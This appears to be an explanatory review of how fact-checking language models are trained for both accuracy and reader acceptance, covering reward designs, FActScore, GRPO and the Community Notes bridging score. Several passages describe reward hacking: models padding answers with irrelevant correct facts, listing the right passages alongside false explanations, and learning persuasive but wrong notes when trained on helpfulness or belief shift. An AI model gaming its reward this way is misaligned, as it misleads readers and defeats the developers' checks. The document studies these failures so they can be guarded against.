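# Training fact-checking models for both accuracy and human acceptance

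## What does it mean for a fact-check to be accurate and acceptable?

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a public claim is true and to explain that judgement to readers. Most current systems run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. Each fact-check contains a verdict (true, false, not enough evidence) and an explanation, which gives the reasons for it. Both should be accurate. Accuracy and acceptance are separate, because readers ignore many correct corrections and believe some wrong ones.

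AI-written fact-checks already reach the public. On the social platform X, contributors to Community Notes write short notes that add context to posts, and they rate one another's notes. Outside developers have been able to run AI note writers on Community Notes since July 2025, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026).

### From claim to explanation

Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, divide professional fact-checking into nine stages, from monitoring public debate to correcting a verdict after publication, and find that automated systems carry out only some of them. Automated fact-checking usually has four steps: choosing a claim, finding evidence, reaching a verdict and explaining it (Das, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *The State of Human-centered NLP Technology for Fact-checking*).

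Choosing which claims to check depends on whether anyone could check them and whether they are worth the effort. No evidence can settle whether reggae is the most soulful music, an example from Das and colleagues, but a list of medallists can settle whether a named person won Olympic gold. What somebody ate yesterday is a fact, but outsiders have no way to check it. Checkable claims take priority if they could do harm or if they concern many people. At this step, the model may output only yes or no. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 199 papers, also describes models that rewrite a rambling post as one short claim or split a complicated claim into questions.

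*Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2024) uses the example claim that the director of the film *Interstellar* was born in 1960. A search for evidence should return passages that name Christopher Nolan as the director and give his date of birth as 30 July 1970. The output is a ranked list of documents or a few sentences from them. A language model can also write the search queries, but it can invent a passage that no source contains.

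Once it has the evidence, the model picks a label from a fixed set, here "false". Some systems use only true and false, but many add a label for missing evidence, which can itself be a useful verdict. Fact-checking organisations use their own scales, and there is no agreed way to convert between them. The explanation gives the reasons for the label, in a sentence or in several paragraphs. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), an entry in a shared research task, is part of newer work in which the model writes a full article that a fact-checking organisation could publish.

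### Accuracy of the verdict and of the explanation

A verdict is accurate when it matches the ground truth, the reference answer used for scoring. This is usually the label a professional fact-checker gave the same claim, so it is the best answer available but may not be the truth. Small ambiguities in a claim can make the label unreliable. For example, Eldifrawi and colleagues mark the claim that the director of *Legend* is English as false because Brian Helgeland, who directed the 2015 film, is American. But Ridley Scott, who directed the 1985 film of the same name, is English, so a model that answered "true" might have found evidence about his film.

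Explanations are harder to score because each contains several statements and a step from them to the verdict. An accurate explanation makes only statements that agree with the sources, and those statements support the verdict. Kekatos and colleagues observe that developers routinely automate this step without stating a criterion for correctness. They propose that the evidence should entail the explanation, meaning that nobody could accept the evidence and deny the explanation without contradiction.

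Suppose a model correctly labels the *Interstellar* claim false but explains that the film's director, Steven Spielberg, was born in 1946. A test that scores only verdicts would give the model full marks, even though the explanation would mislead the reader about who directed the film.

Errors in fact-checks are often subtle. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) made a model defend wrong verdicts and sorted its defences by type. Some contained faulty logic or invented evidence. Others used evidence from only one side, or argued for a different verdict from the one given.

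Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, measured how often a correct verdict comes with bad reasoning. They gave three models 84 false health claims, each misrepresenting a real study it cites, along with the full text of the study. They then took explanations that came with the correct verdict and split them into lines of reasoning, one for each fallacy the model named. A line passed if it matched the human expert's, or if it was grounded in the study, relevant to the claim and sufficient for the verdict. On a claim about hydroxychloroquine, for example, the expert had named one fallacy and the model added a second, which also passed. The share of lines that failed was 18.3 per cent for GPT-5, 19.7 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 13.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest failure rate but caught only 45 per cent of the false claims, against 75 per cent for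 GPT-5 and 73 per cent for Qwen3-32B. These figures are rough, because a single author did the human checks of grounding, and because a set with no true claims overstates the accuracy of any model that tends to answer "incorrect".

Readers can't be relied on to catch errors in an explanation. In the *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) experiment, which tested moral rather than factual reasoning, participants' trust was more closely tied to whether they agreed with the verdict than to whether they detected errors, and they missed omissions more often than contradictions or invented facts. The ten professionals interviewed in *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) wanted explanations to show the path from evidence to verdict, refer to specific evidence, and admit what remained uncertain, all of which would make errors easier to check for.

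### Understood, believed, approved of

Acceptability is how well readers receive a fact-check, and it covers three outcomes. A reader understands a fact-check if she can say what it asserts and why. She believes it if her view of the claim comes to agree with the verdict; the change in her stated belief after reading is called belief shift. She approves of it if she rates it as helpful, clear or fair.

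In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) presented participants with claims, including one that a windmill never produces as much energy as went into building it. This claim misrepresents a quotation that said a badly placed windmill may never generate as much energy as was used to build it, while one on a good site could do so in three years or less. A note under a post with this claim might give the whole quotation and a link. A man who has opposed wind farms for years could understand the note and rate it helpful, because it is polite and shows its source, but not believe it and go on thinking that windmills waste energy. His neighbour might stop believing the claim on seeing the word "misquoted" but be unable to say what the original quotation was.

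The experiment itself found a gap of this kind. Its 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI verdict and two documents of evidence they could open. Some also got a written explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty, while the rest got only a restatement of the verdict and its certainty. On a five-point scale, participants rated the two kinds of explanation 3.88 and 3.80 for helpfulness, compared with 3.32 for the restatement. But the explanations did not change participants' trust in the system or how often they chose to use its verdict instead of doing more research, perhaps because everyone could open the evidence.

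*Trust Me on This* (2026) makes the same distinction between finding an answer useful and trusting it. Whether people understand an answer is a separate matter. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports a noticeable gap between the side an AI answer took and the side participants thought it took. Community Notes measures approval. It shows a note to all users only once the note has Helpful status, which depends on a bridging score that is high only when raters who usually disagree both find the note helpful.

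### The four cases and their costs

| | Readers accept it | Readers do not accept it |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | Beliefs improve, at the price of the work and the delay | The false claim keeps spreading |
| **Inaccurate** | Readers take on a new error or lose confidence in something true | Wasted effort, and perhaps less trust in the next fact-check |

In two experiments reported in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed the headlines with a fact-checking chatbot, and rated them again. When the chatbot correctly called a headline true, trust rose by 0.93 points in one experiment and 1.09 in the other. When it correctly called one false, trust fell by 0.78 and 0.85. When it wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by 0.96 and 1.02 points, about as much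 as it rose when the chatbot correctly called one true. When it wrongly called a false headline true, trust rose by 0.45 and 0.27.

An older experiment found the same harm but no overall benefit. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, a model long since superseded, on 2,159 participants. The model identified 90 per cent of the false headlines as false but only 15 per cent of the true ones as true. When it wrongly called a true headline false, belief in that headline dropped by 12.75 percentage points. Overall, its fact-checks did not make participants better at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by humans improved that ability by 18 points.

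Accurate fact-checks on X often fail to win acceptance. Laprevotte reports that only 9 per cent of notes reach Helpful status, on average 26 hours after the post, when most of its audience has moved on. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), 91 per cent of posts with at least one proposed note never show any. Many of those notes may deserve to stay hidden, but the same review cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74 per cent of accurate notes about the 2024 US election never reached users. Studies that Laprevotte cites found that reshares of misleading posts fall by 45 to 62 per cent once a note appears, which gives some idea of the effect that accurate but unshown notes could have had.

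Rejecting a wrong fact-check protects the reader, but the error may also make them doubt a later verdict that is right. Some participants in the windmill experiment wrote that a verdict at odds with the evidence made the AI seem less trustworthy.

A small calculation shows why neither goal will do alone. Take the first experiment of He and colleagues, and let *a* be the share of true headlines that the chatbot labels correctly. If one leaves out "unverifiable" verdicts and treats all headlines alike, the average change in trust is

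*s* × [0.93*a* − 0.96(1 − *a*)]

where *s* is how strongly readers respond, with 1 for the participants in the experiment. If readers ignore the chatbot, *s* is zero and so is the result, however accurate the verdicts. If *a* falls below about 51 per cent, the bracket turns negative, and anything that makes the chatbot more convincing makes matters worse. Even at 90 per cent, doubling *s* doubles the damage from each mistake. The ideal is a reader who responds to right verdicts and not to wrong ones, and people manage this only in part: in the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants used 73 per cent of the correct AI verdicts and 36 per cent of the incorrect ones.

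### How training moves a model

After its initial training, a language model continues text but does not reliably carry out tasks. Developers then train it further, using methods that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes in detail.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects claims with their evidence, pairs each with a good verdict and explanation, and adjusts the model to make it more likely to produce those verdicts and explanations. According to Lambert, this mostly teaches the model format and how to follow instructions. The model learns to imitate the examples, and the procedure does not treat a false sentence as worse than a clumsy one.

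Learning from preferences starts from comparisons. People read two explanations and pick the better one, which is easier than writing a perfect one. Some methods train on these pairs directly, making the chosen text more likely relative to the rejected one. Others first train a reward model, a second model that predicts the human judgement. In the standard version it gives each text a score *r*, and the predicted probability that people prefer text A to text B is

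1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

When a reward model gives two texts equal scores, it predicts that a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. A two-point lead means an 88 per cent chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring text. The model can score far more texts than people could read. It also learns the raters' preferences, so if they favour confident prose, it gives confident prose high scores.

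In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own texts, and training pushes it to increase the reward, a number assigned to each text. The reward can come from a reward model or from a direct check, such as whether the verdict matches the ground truth. A direct check works well for the verdict's accuracy, but measuring acceptability requires people's judgments or a model that predicts them.

A widely used form of reinforcement learning is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training compares each with the group:

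advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model checks one claim four times and gets the verdict right twice, earning rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Subtracting the average reward, 0.5, and dividing by the standard deviation, also 0.5, gives the right answers an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, within a limit on how far one update can go. If all four answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that claim. PPO, the earlier method, needed another trained model to estimate the expected reward. Using the group average instead takes less computation.

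A reward model only estimates what people want, and long training against it can produce texts that score well but that people would dislike. To limit this, developers usually keep a frozen copy of the starting model and subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's word probabilities have moved from the copy's. A weight sets how strict the penalty is. If it is too high, the model barely changes, and if it is too low, the model can drift toward whatever earns a high reward. Some developers omit the penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for example, leaves it out of the objective for mathematical problems where fixed rules check the answers. Fixed rules are probably harder to exploit than a reward model, but a rule that checks only the verdict would always pass the Spielberg explanation.

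## How are accuracy and acceptability turned into training signals?

Developers can reward accuracy in the verdict alone or in every statement in the explanation. The reward for acceptability depends on whose response they measure and how.

### Rewarding the right verdict

The simplest accuracy reward depends only on the verdict. A model that guesses among three labels will be right about a third of the time, and when the guess is right, training reinforces both it and the reasoning before it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that GRPO reinforces any output that passes the check, including false positives.

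He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, designed a reward that makes guessing less profitable. Their model receives a claim and may search a collection of documents up to three times. It then labels the claim (supported, refuted or not enough information) and lists the passages it relied on. The reward is

label × validity + evidence + format

The label term is 2 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The evidence term is the number of passages on both the model's list and the reference list, divided by the number on either list. The format term is 1 if the output follows the required layout. The validity weight is 1 if the model found every reference passage, 0.5 if it found more than half, and 0 otherwise. When the correct label is "not enough information", the weight is always 1, because there is often no passage to find.

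Take a false claim with four reference passages. In all four cases below, the layout is correct.

| The model's answer | Label × validity | Evidence | Format | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, all four passages | 2 × 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Right verdict, three of the four and one irrelevant passage | 2 × 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Wrong verdict, all four passages | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right verdict, one of the four passages | 2 × 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |

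The reward is lower for a correct verdict with insufficient evidence than for a wrong verdict with the right evidence. Training with this reward raised verdict accuracy by up to 22 percentage points, and He, Qian and colleagues credit the validity weight with keeping the model from exploiting the label term. But the reward checks evidence only by which passages the model lists, so a model could list the right ones, give the right verdict and still incorrectly write that Steven Spielberg directed *Interstellar*.

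### Scoring a text claim by claim

Developers score the explanation itself by breaking it into parts. FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, established this approach. One language model splits a text into atomic facts, statements small enough to be true or false on their own. A second model checks whether a reference text, such as a Wikipedia article, supports each one. The score is the share of facts that are supported. For example, the phrase "Yo-Yo Ma, a flautist born in Paris in 1951" contains three atomic facts, but only the birthplace is correct. Ma is a cellist and was born in 1955, so the phrase scores one third.

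People can also check facts, but this is slow and expensive. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites figures showing that professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check one machine-written biography, and that checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000. Automatic scoring made it affordable to train models on such judgements.

Tian and colleagues turned accuracy scores into preferences. For each of 296 well-known people, they had a model write ten short biographies, and they scored each one with FActScore. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, and in each pair the higher-scoring text was treated as the preferred one. They dropped ties and trained directly on the remaining pairs. A Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters trained this way had a factual error rate 58 per cent lower on biographies and 40 per cent lower on medical questions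 than Llama-2-chat, the version of the same model that Meta had trained on human preferences. Some of that gap may be because the new model had trained on these two kinds of text. FActScore also supplied both the training signal and the test, so any error it makes consistently would not show up in the results.

The same team also tried scoring facts without sources. They turned each fact into a question, such as which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, had a model answer it 20 times, and used the share of the most common answer as the score. If 18 of the answers are "cello", the fact scores 0.9. This measures the model's consistency, so a misconception it repeats all 20 times scores 1.0. Only the version that checked Wikipedia produced texts with both more correct facts and fewer wrong ones, though the version without sources came close.

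### Why precision alone rewards saying little

A text's precision is the share of its facts that are supported. A text with a single supported fact scores 100 per cent, higher than a text with 48 supported facts out of 50, which scores 96 per cent. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that training on a factuality score alone made answers much shorter and less detailed.

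Paying for detail as well opens another loophole. In one of their early experiments, the model answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney, and went on to list a large number of correct facts about immigration law. Their final reward therefore has three parts:

F/(T + 1) + *a* × log(1 + F) + *b* × W

T is the number of facts in the answer and F is the number that are supported, so the first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second term rewards detail, with a slightly smaller reward for each additional fact. W is 1 if a language model judge rates the answer better than one from the starting model and 0 otherwise, which penalises irrelevance. The developer chooses the weights *a* and *b*.

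That choice determines how many true statements offset a false one. An answer with ten facts, all supported, gets 0.909 for the first part, while an answer with 30 facts, 27 of them supported, gets 0.871. The logarithms are 2.40 and 3.33, so if *a* is larger than about 0.04 and the judge treats the two answers alike, the longer one gets the higher reward despite its three unsupported statements. That may be acceptable in a general assistant, but it looks worse in a fact-check, where one false statement can discredit the rest.

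On six sets of test questions, the trained model's share of unsupported facts fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and its answers contained 23 per cent more supported facts. The judge preferred its answers to the original model's more than half the time. Training was feasible because Chen and colleagues had cut the time to check one answer from two minutes to under five seconds.

Counting the facts in an answer doesn't measure whether it includes the important ones. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a checklist. Before training, the model answers each question eight times. Software extracts the facts from all eight answers and builds the checklist from the important ones that Wikipedia supports. During training, each item counts as matched, contradicted or missing. If an answer matches six of ten items, contradicts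 one and omits three, its recall is 6/10 and its precision on the list is 6/7. An answer that matches one item and omits the rest has perfect precision but a recall of 1/10. A separate model scores the truth of statements, including those not on the list.

In their experiments, rewards built on FActScore consistently raised precision but lowered recall, and the checklist gave the best balance of the two. However, the checklist can hold only facts that the model produced in one of its eight attempts, so the reward trains the model to state facts it can already produce. This matters for fact-checking because the checklist may lack the fact needed to settle a new claim.

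*Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses a stricter alternative for comparison, a binary reward that penalises any inconsistency between the text and the documents retrieved to check it, so true statements cannot make up for a false one. If each statement independently has a 95 per cent chance of being right, an explanation with five statements is free of errors 77 per cent of the time, and one with 20 statements only 36 per cent. This reward therefore puts even more pressure on the model to say little. A GRPO group in which every explanation contains an error also provides no training signal.

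None of these rewards catches every misleading text. For example, an explanation of the windmill quotation could correctly report the part about badly placed windmills but omit the part about good sites. Every fact in the explanation would be supported, and a checklist would catch the omission only if it included that part.

### Where the ground truth runs out

Every accuracy reward treats some reference as correct, but reference labels can be wrong or open to dispute. He, Qian and colleagues found ambiguous or badly labelled claims in their two training collections, so they gave GPT-4o every claim with its evidence and kept only the claims for which it reproduced the reference label and passages exactly, about 70 per cent of the total. This filter removes mislabelled claims, but it also removes correctly labelled ones that GPT-4o got wrong, which may be the ones a model could learn most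 from.

Evidence can also be missing. A true statement about a local official may have no support in Wikipedia, and methods differ in how they treat such statements. FActScore counts them as unsupported, which teaches a model to stick to well-documented facts. Li, Wang and colleagues label them "not enough information" and leave them out of their training data. In *Veri-R1*, "not enough information" is a verdict that can earn the full reward. He, Qian and colleagues found that larger models tend to avoid that verdict, even though it is sometimes correct.

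News claims can become false after they are labeled. A post that gives an earthquake's death toll as 12 may be true on Monday and false by Thursday, and a label from Monday will keep rewarding the wrong answer. The checklist method relies on a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025, so anything that changed later counts as an error. Chen and colleagues check facts with live web searches, which stay current, but the same text can then earn a different reward a month later. This is a serious problem for fact-checking in particular, because people most want a claim checked when it is new, which is when the reference is weakest.

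### Four ways to measure acceptance

| Signal | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings | Whether professionals approve of the text | Experts fill gaps that would confuse other readers, and there are few of them |
| User ratings | Whether the people who chose to rate the text approve of it | Raters pick what they rate, and ratings depend on when and where the text appears |
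| Belief shift | Whether readers' belief in the claim changes | A false text can change beliefs too, and results depend on how the question is put |
| Simulated readers | How a model expects readers to respond | Training can exploit the model's mistakes about people |

These signals can give different results for the same text. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), in which Twitter staff described the system that became Community Notes, reports a survey of 15,935 Twitter users from April 2022. Some saw a potentially misleading tweet alone and others saw it with a note. Those who saw a note chosen by the system's algorithm were 26 per cent less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim, but the note had no significant effect on whether they judged the tweet accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that many people accept that a claim is wrong but still call the tweet accurate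 because it seems to express some larger truth. A developer who rewarded belief shift would conclude that the notes worked or that they did nothing, depending on which question the survey asked.

A third group in the survey rated the notes themselves. Nearly 80 per cent of Democrats found them helpful, but only about half of Republicans did. The notes' effect on agreement with the tweet did not differ significantly between the two parties, so the notes may have changed Republicans' beliefs as much as Democrats' despite the lower ratings.

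Users choose what to rate, and research that Laprevotte cites found that Community Notes contributors disproportionately rate content they disagree with. Paying people to rate a fixed set of texts avoids this, but paid raters may give the answers they think the researchers want. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) give this problem as one reason for studying ratings on the live platform.

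Belief shift is also hard to measure at the scale reinforcement learning needs. Training requires scores for thousands of texts, and scoring each one means comparing its readers with a control group or questioning the same people before and after they read it. A developer who rewards belief shift without testing accuracy trains the model to persuade readers whether or not its claims are true.

Simulated readers are fast enough for training. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose a reward model that predicts how different types of user would rate a note and combines the predictions into a single score. A simulated reader can also play a novice, so that the reward reflects whether the text is understandable, which ratings reveal little about. Li, De and colleagues also warn that if helpfulness ratings do not match accuracy perfectly,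 a model that maximises helpfulness may learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong.

### The bridging score

Community Notes has the largest public supply of user ratings for fact-checks. A simple average of them would favour whichever political side had more raters, so the system estimates how much of each rating comes from shared politics and removes it. Wojcik and colleagues predict each rating with the formula

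rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

where "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0.

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the leniency of user u, positive for someone who calls most notes helpful and negative for a harsh rater.
- f_u is the user's viewpoint and f_n the note's viewpoint. Their product is positive when the two have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs.
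- i_n is what remains: the helpfulness of note n that neither leniency nor shared viewpoint can explain. This is the bridging score.

The system uses only the ratings, with no information about anyone's politics. It looks for the values of μ, i_u, i_n, f_u and f_n that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings. People who consistently rate the same notes alike end up with similar viewpoint values. Li and Bakker write that, in practice, negative values go with left-leaning raters and positive values with right-leaning ones, although the formula would work equally well with the signs reversed.

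An example shows how the score differs from an average. Let μ be 0.5, let every user's leniency be 0, and let viewpoints be either +1 or −1. Nine raters on the +1 side rate a note 1, and one rater on the −1 side rates it 0. The formula then requires

0.5 + i_n + f_n = 1 for the nine, and 0.5 + i_n − f_n = 0 for the one.

Adding the two equations gives 1 + 2·i_n = 1, so i_n = 0 and f_n = 0.5. Ninety per cent of raters approve of the note, but its bridging score is zero because viewpoint explains every rating. If all ten rate the note 1, the second equation becomes 0.5 + i_n − f_n = 1, which gives i_n = 0.5 and f_n = 0. The note then has the highest bridging score possible in this example.

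More generally, if the average rating is A on one side and B on the other, then

i_n = (A + B)/2 − 0.5

The number of raters on each side doesn't affect the score, so one dissenter on the −1 side counts as much as nine supporters on the +1 side. A note needs a score of at least 0.40 to be shown to everyone. In the example, it would reach that score with an average of 0.9 on both sides, or with 1 on one side and 0.8 on the other. X also requires f_n to be between −0.5 and 0.5, and applies further tests.

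Wojcik and colleagues compared this method with an earlier rule that selected notes if at least 84 per cent of raters called them helpful. In a survey in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the bridging method were 41 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22 per cent for notes chosen by the earlier rule. The researchers used that survey to choose among several methods, so the bridging method's result was probably partly due to luck. The later survey, which used new notes, gave the 26 per cent reported above. Approval of the bridging method's notes was about three percentage points higher than approval of the alternatives among Democrats and about ten points higher among Republicans.

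A note can score highly without being true. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) state that note quality has no ground truth, so researchers can test the algorithm only for properties such as stability and resistance to manipulation. If people on both sides share a misconception, a note that repeats it can score as well as a correct one.

### Why notes with few ratings score lower

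The example left out regularisation, which adds a penalty to the prediction error that the system minimises. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each estimated value for μ, i_u and i_n, and 0.03 times the square for f_u and f_n. Because the penalty on viewpoint values is five times smaller, the system favours explaining a rating by viewpoint over crediting the note. Wojcik and colleagues set the weights this way because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one.

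If only one side has rated a note, and every rater has the viewpoint +1 and rates it 1, the ratings require only that i_n + f_n = 0.5. The penalty then determines how that total is divided. Even with a very large number of ratings, the penalty is smallest when i_n is about 0.08 and f_n is about 0.42, so i_n stays far below 0.40.

The other effect concerns the number of ratings. Each note's penalty is fixed, as *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains, while the weight of the data grows with every rating, so the penalty pulls notes with few ratings more strongly towards zero. Laprevotte puts this into a formula for a note with k ratings:

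i_n = r̄ × k/(k + 8.97)

Here r̄ is the average of what remains of each rating after subtracting μ, the rater's leniency and the viewpoint term. The note's score would approach r̄ if similar ratings kept arriving. The score is calculated as if about nine imaginary raters, each with a remainder of zero, had already rated the note.

If equal numbers of raters from both sides all rate a note 1, and r̄ is 0.5 as in the example, the note scores 0.26 with ten ratings and 0.35 with 20. It needs 36 ratings to reach the threshold of 0.40, even though nobody has objected to it. One more "helpful" rating can then push it back below the threshold. If the new rater is lenient, with an i_u of 0.3, subtracting r̄ and i_u from the rating leaves only 0.2, and the score drops from 0.400 to 0.396.

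This delay affects many notes. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that passed the core algorithm's other tests and lacked only the required score. For 34 per cent of them, r̄ was already high enough and only the number of ratings was too low. Many of these notes will never get more ratings, since 44 per cent of the older ones received none from qualified raters after the first day. The caution is still useful, because without it a handful of friends could publish a note.

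The score's dependence on the number of ratings is a source of error for a developer who wants to use it as a reward. Li and Bakker ran an AI note writer on X and compared its notes with human ones on the same posts. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66 per cent of the human notes came first. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22. With r̄ at 0.5, that difference alone would give scores of 0.43 and 0.36, one above the threshold and the other below it. A model trained on the raw scores would partly learn to write early and about popular posts. Dividing the score by k/(k + 8.97) corrects for this but makes scores based on a few ratings much noisier.

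The standard formula gives all raters the same influence over i_n. Goyal and colleagues instead estimate how closely each person's ratings, with politics removed, follow the emerging view of a note's quality, and give more influence to people whose ratings follow it closely. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, their method matched the accuracy of the standard one with 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings. Accuracy here means agreement with the score a note gets once many people have rated it, not with the facts.

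### Predicting helpfulness from the text

A newly generated note has no ratings, so training a model on approval requires predicting them. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (Xing, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for this, built from X's public records for 2021 to 2024. It covers 104,966 posts with their notes, 58,569 of them in English. The researchers labelled each note helpful or unhelpful by running X's own scoring algorithm. Each note also has one or more of 18 reasons that raters can tick, eight for helpful notes and ten for unhelpful ones. The most common reasons for approval are that a note is clear, gives important context or addresses the claim. Raters most often object that a note is unnecessary, misses key points or contains opinion and speculation.

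Predicting the label was fairly easy. Mistral-7B, a small language model fine-tuned on the English notes, reached an F1 score of 0.92 out of 1. F1 combines precision (here, the share of notes predicted to be helpful that really are) with recall (the share of helpful notes that the model finds). Predicting the reasons was much harder. The best basic models scored 0.665 for English and 0.693 for other languages.

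X never defined its reasons precisely, so Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o write definitions from 40 sample notes for each reason and then refined them automatically. The definitions raised Llama 3.1-8B's score for predicting reasons from 0.126 to 0.344 without training on the task. Models trained on the task gained about 0.01, and the best English result rose to 0.677. For training a note writer, the reasons may be more useful than the helpfulness label, because a reason such as "misses key points" indicates what to change.

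The score of 0.92 is less impressive than it looks because the dataset contains only clear cases. It leaves out every note that still needed more ratings, and those are the great majority of notes on X. About two thirds of the posts in the dataset have only helpful notes, so if F1 refers to the helpful class, a program that called every note helpful would score about 0.8. A model being trained to write notes would produce many borderline ones, and the predictor hasn't been tested on those.

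The predictor also sees only the post and the note. It looks up no sources, so it must rely on wording, topic and whatever it learned in training. If the text alone predicts approval this well, a false note with the right tone and a plausible link could probably earn a high reward. Xing and colleagues tested how far helpfulness overlaps with the quality of evidence by using their predictors to detect evidence too thin to support a verdict. The best reached an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the same model trained on that task, but two others scored little more than 0.6. Helpfulness predictions also improved verdicts only slightly. Giving them to Llama 3.1-8B along with the evidence raised its score on climate change claims from 0.517 to at most 0.535.

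## Do readers' ratings track accuracy?

A model trained to predict ratings learns the raters' mistakes along with their good judgement. Raters on Community Notes sometimes approve notes that are wrong and fail to approve notes that are right. How often each happens depends on what counts as accurate and on why a note went without approval.

### Approved but wrong

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, tested whether health notes that raters had approved would hold up under closer examination. They collected the public English-language notes on X up to August 2025 and kept the 30,791 about health. Raters had reached a verdict on only 3,713 of these, rating 2,971 Helpful and 742 Not Helpful. They took the 634 Not Helpful notes that still had valid links and drew an equal number of Helpful ones.

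Each note then went through three tests in order, stopping at the first one it failed. The relevance test required at least one of the note's sources to help a reader judge the post's claim. The correctness test required the note to represent its sources without distortion. The helpfulness test required the note's text to help readers understand or assess the post. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, judged relevance and correctness. HealthJudge, a small medical model that Wu and colleagues had trained on the crowd's verdicts, judged helpfulness.

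| Crowd's verdict | Notes | Relevant | Also correct | Also helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 634 | 566 (89.27%) | 477 (75.24%) | 464 (73.19%) |
| Not Helpful | 634 | 453 (71.45%) | 281 (44.32%) | 35 (5.52%) |

Only 73.19 per cent of the notes that the crowd rated Helpful passed all three tests. Of the 170 that failed, 68 cited nothing relevant, 89 misrepresented a source and 13 failed on helpfulness.

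One irrelevant source came from a note on a post that falsely claimed the American Heart Association had warned of an irreversible heart condition in 90 per cent of people vaccinated against COVID-19. The note linked to the association's page on the general risks of heart disease, which did not mention vaccines, but raters still approved it.

Two human experts read the 89 notes that had relevant sources but misrepresented them, and discussed each one until they agreed on what had gone wrong. Some notes made claims their sources did not support. Others got details of the source wrong, or drew a broader conclusion than the evidence allowed, as a note would if it applied a result about one age group to everyone.

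Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often reward fluent writing over accuracy. But raters who already know that a post is false may approve a note without opening its links, which would explain the failures just as well. A model trained on such ratings could learn to attach any link that looks respectable.

### What the tests can and cannot detect

In this study, a note is "correct" if it is faithful to the sources it cites, whether or not it is true. A note that repeats a mistaken source would pass, and a note that rightly rejects the heart-condition claim could fail because its link is useless.

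The judge, GPT-4.1, also saw only one passage from each source, the 512 tokens (roughly 400 words) most similar to the post. If a volunteer had taken a fact from elsewhere on the page, the note could look unsupported. Helpful notes had more chances to fail, because one distorted source was enough to fail a note and they had more links on average (2.1, against 1.4 for Not Helpful notes).

Three graduate students checked 100 of GPT-4.1's relevance decisions and 100 of its correctness decisions. The majority accepted all of the relevance decisions and 99 of the correctness decisions. But the students worked from the same short passages as GPT-4.1 and could see its reasoning. Their agreement suggests that the model read the passages sensibly, but it doesn't show what the rest of the page contained.

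The helpfulness test adds little evidence, because HealthJudge was trained on many of the verdicts it was supposed to check. Wu and colleagues held back only 200 of the 742 Not Helpful notes from training, so HealthJudge must have trained on at least 434 of the 634 in the table. It is no surprise that it rejected 246 of the 281 Not Helpful notes that reached it.

The relevance and correctness tests are more informative. Raters had approved 63 per cent of the 758 notes that passed both tests and 31 per cent of the 510 that failed at least one. These shares come from a sample with equal numbers of approved and rejected notes, so they would differ on the live platform, where approved health notes outnumber rejected ones by four to one. Still, ratings track accuracy to some extent, though not closely enough to replace a check of the sources.

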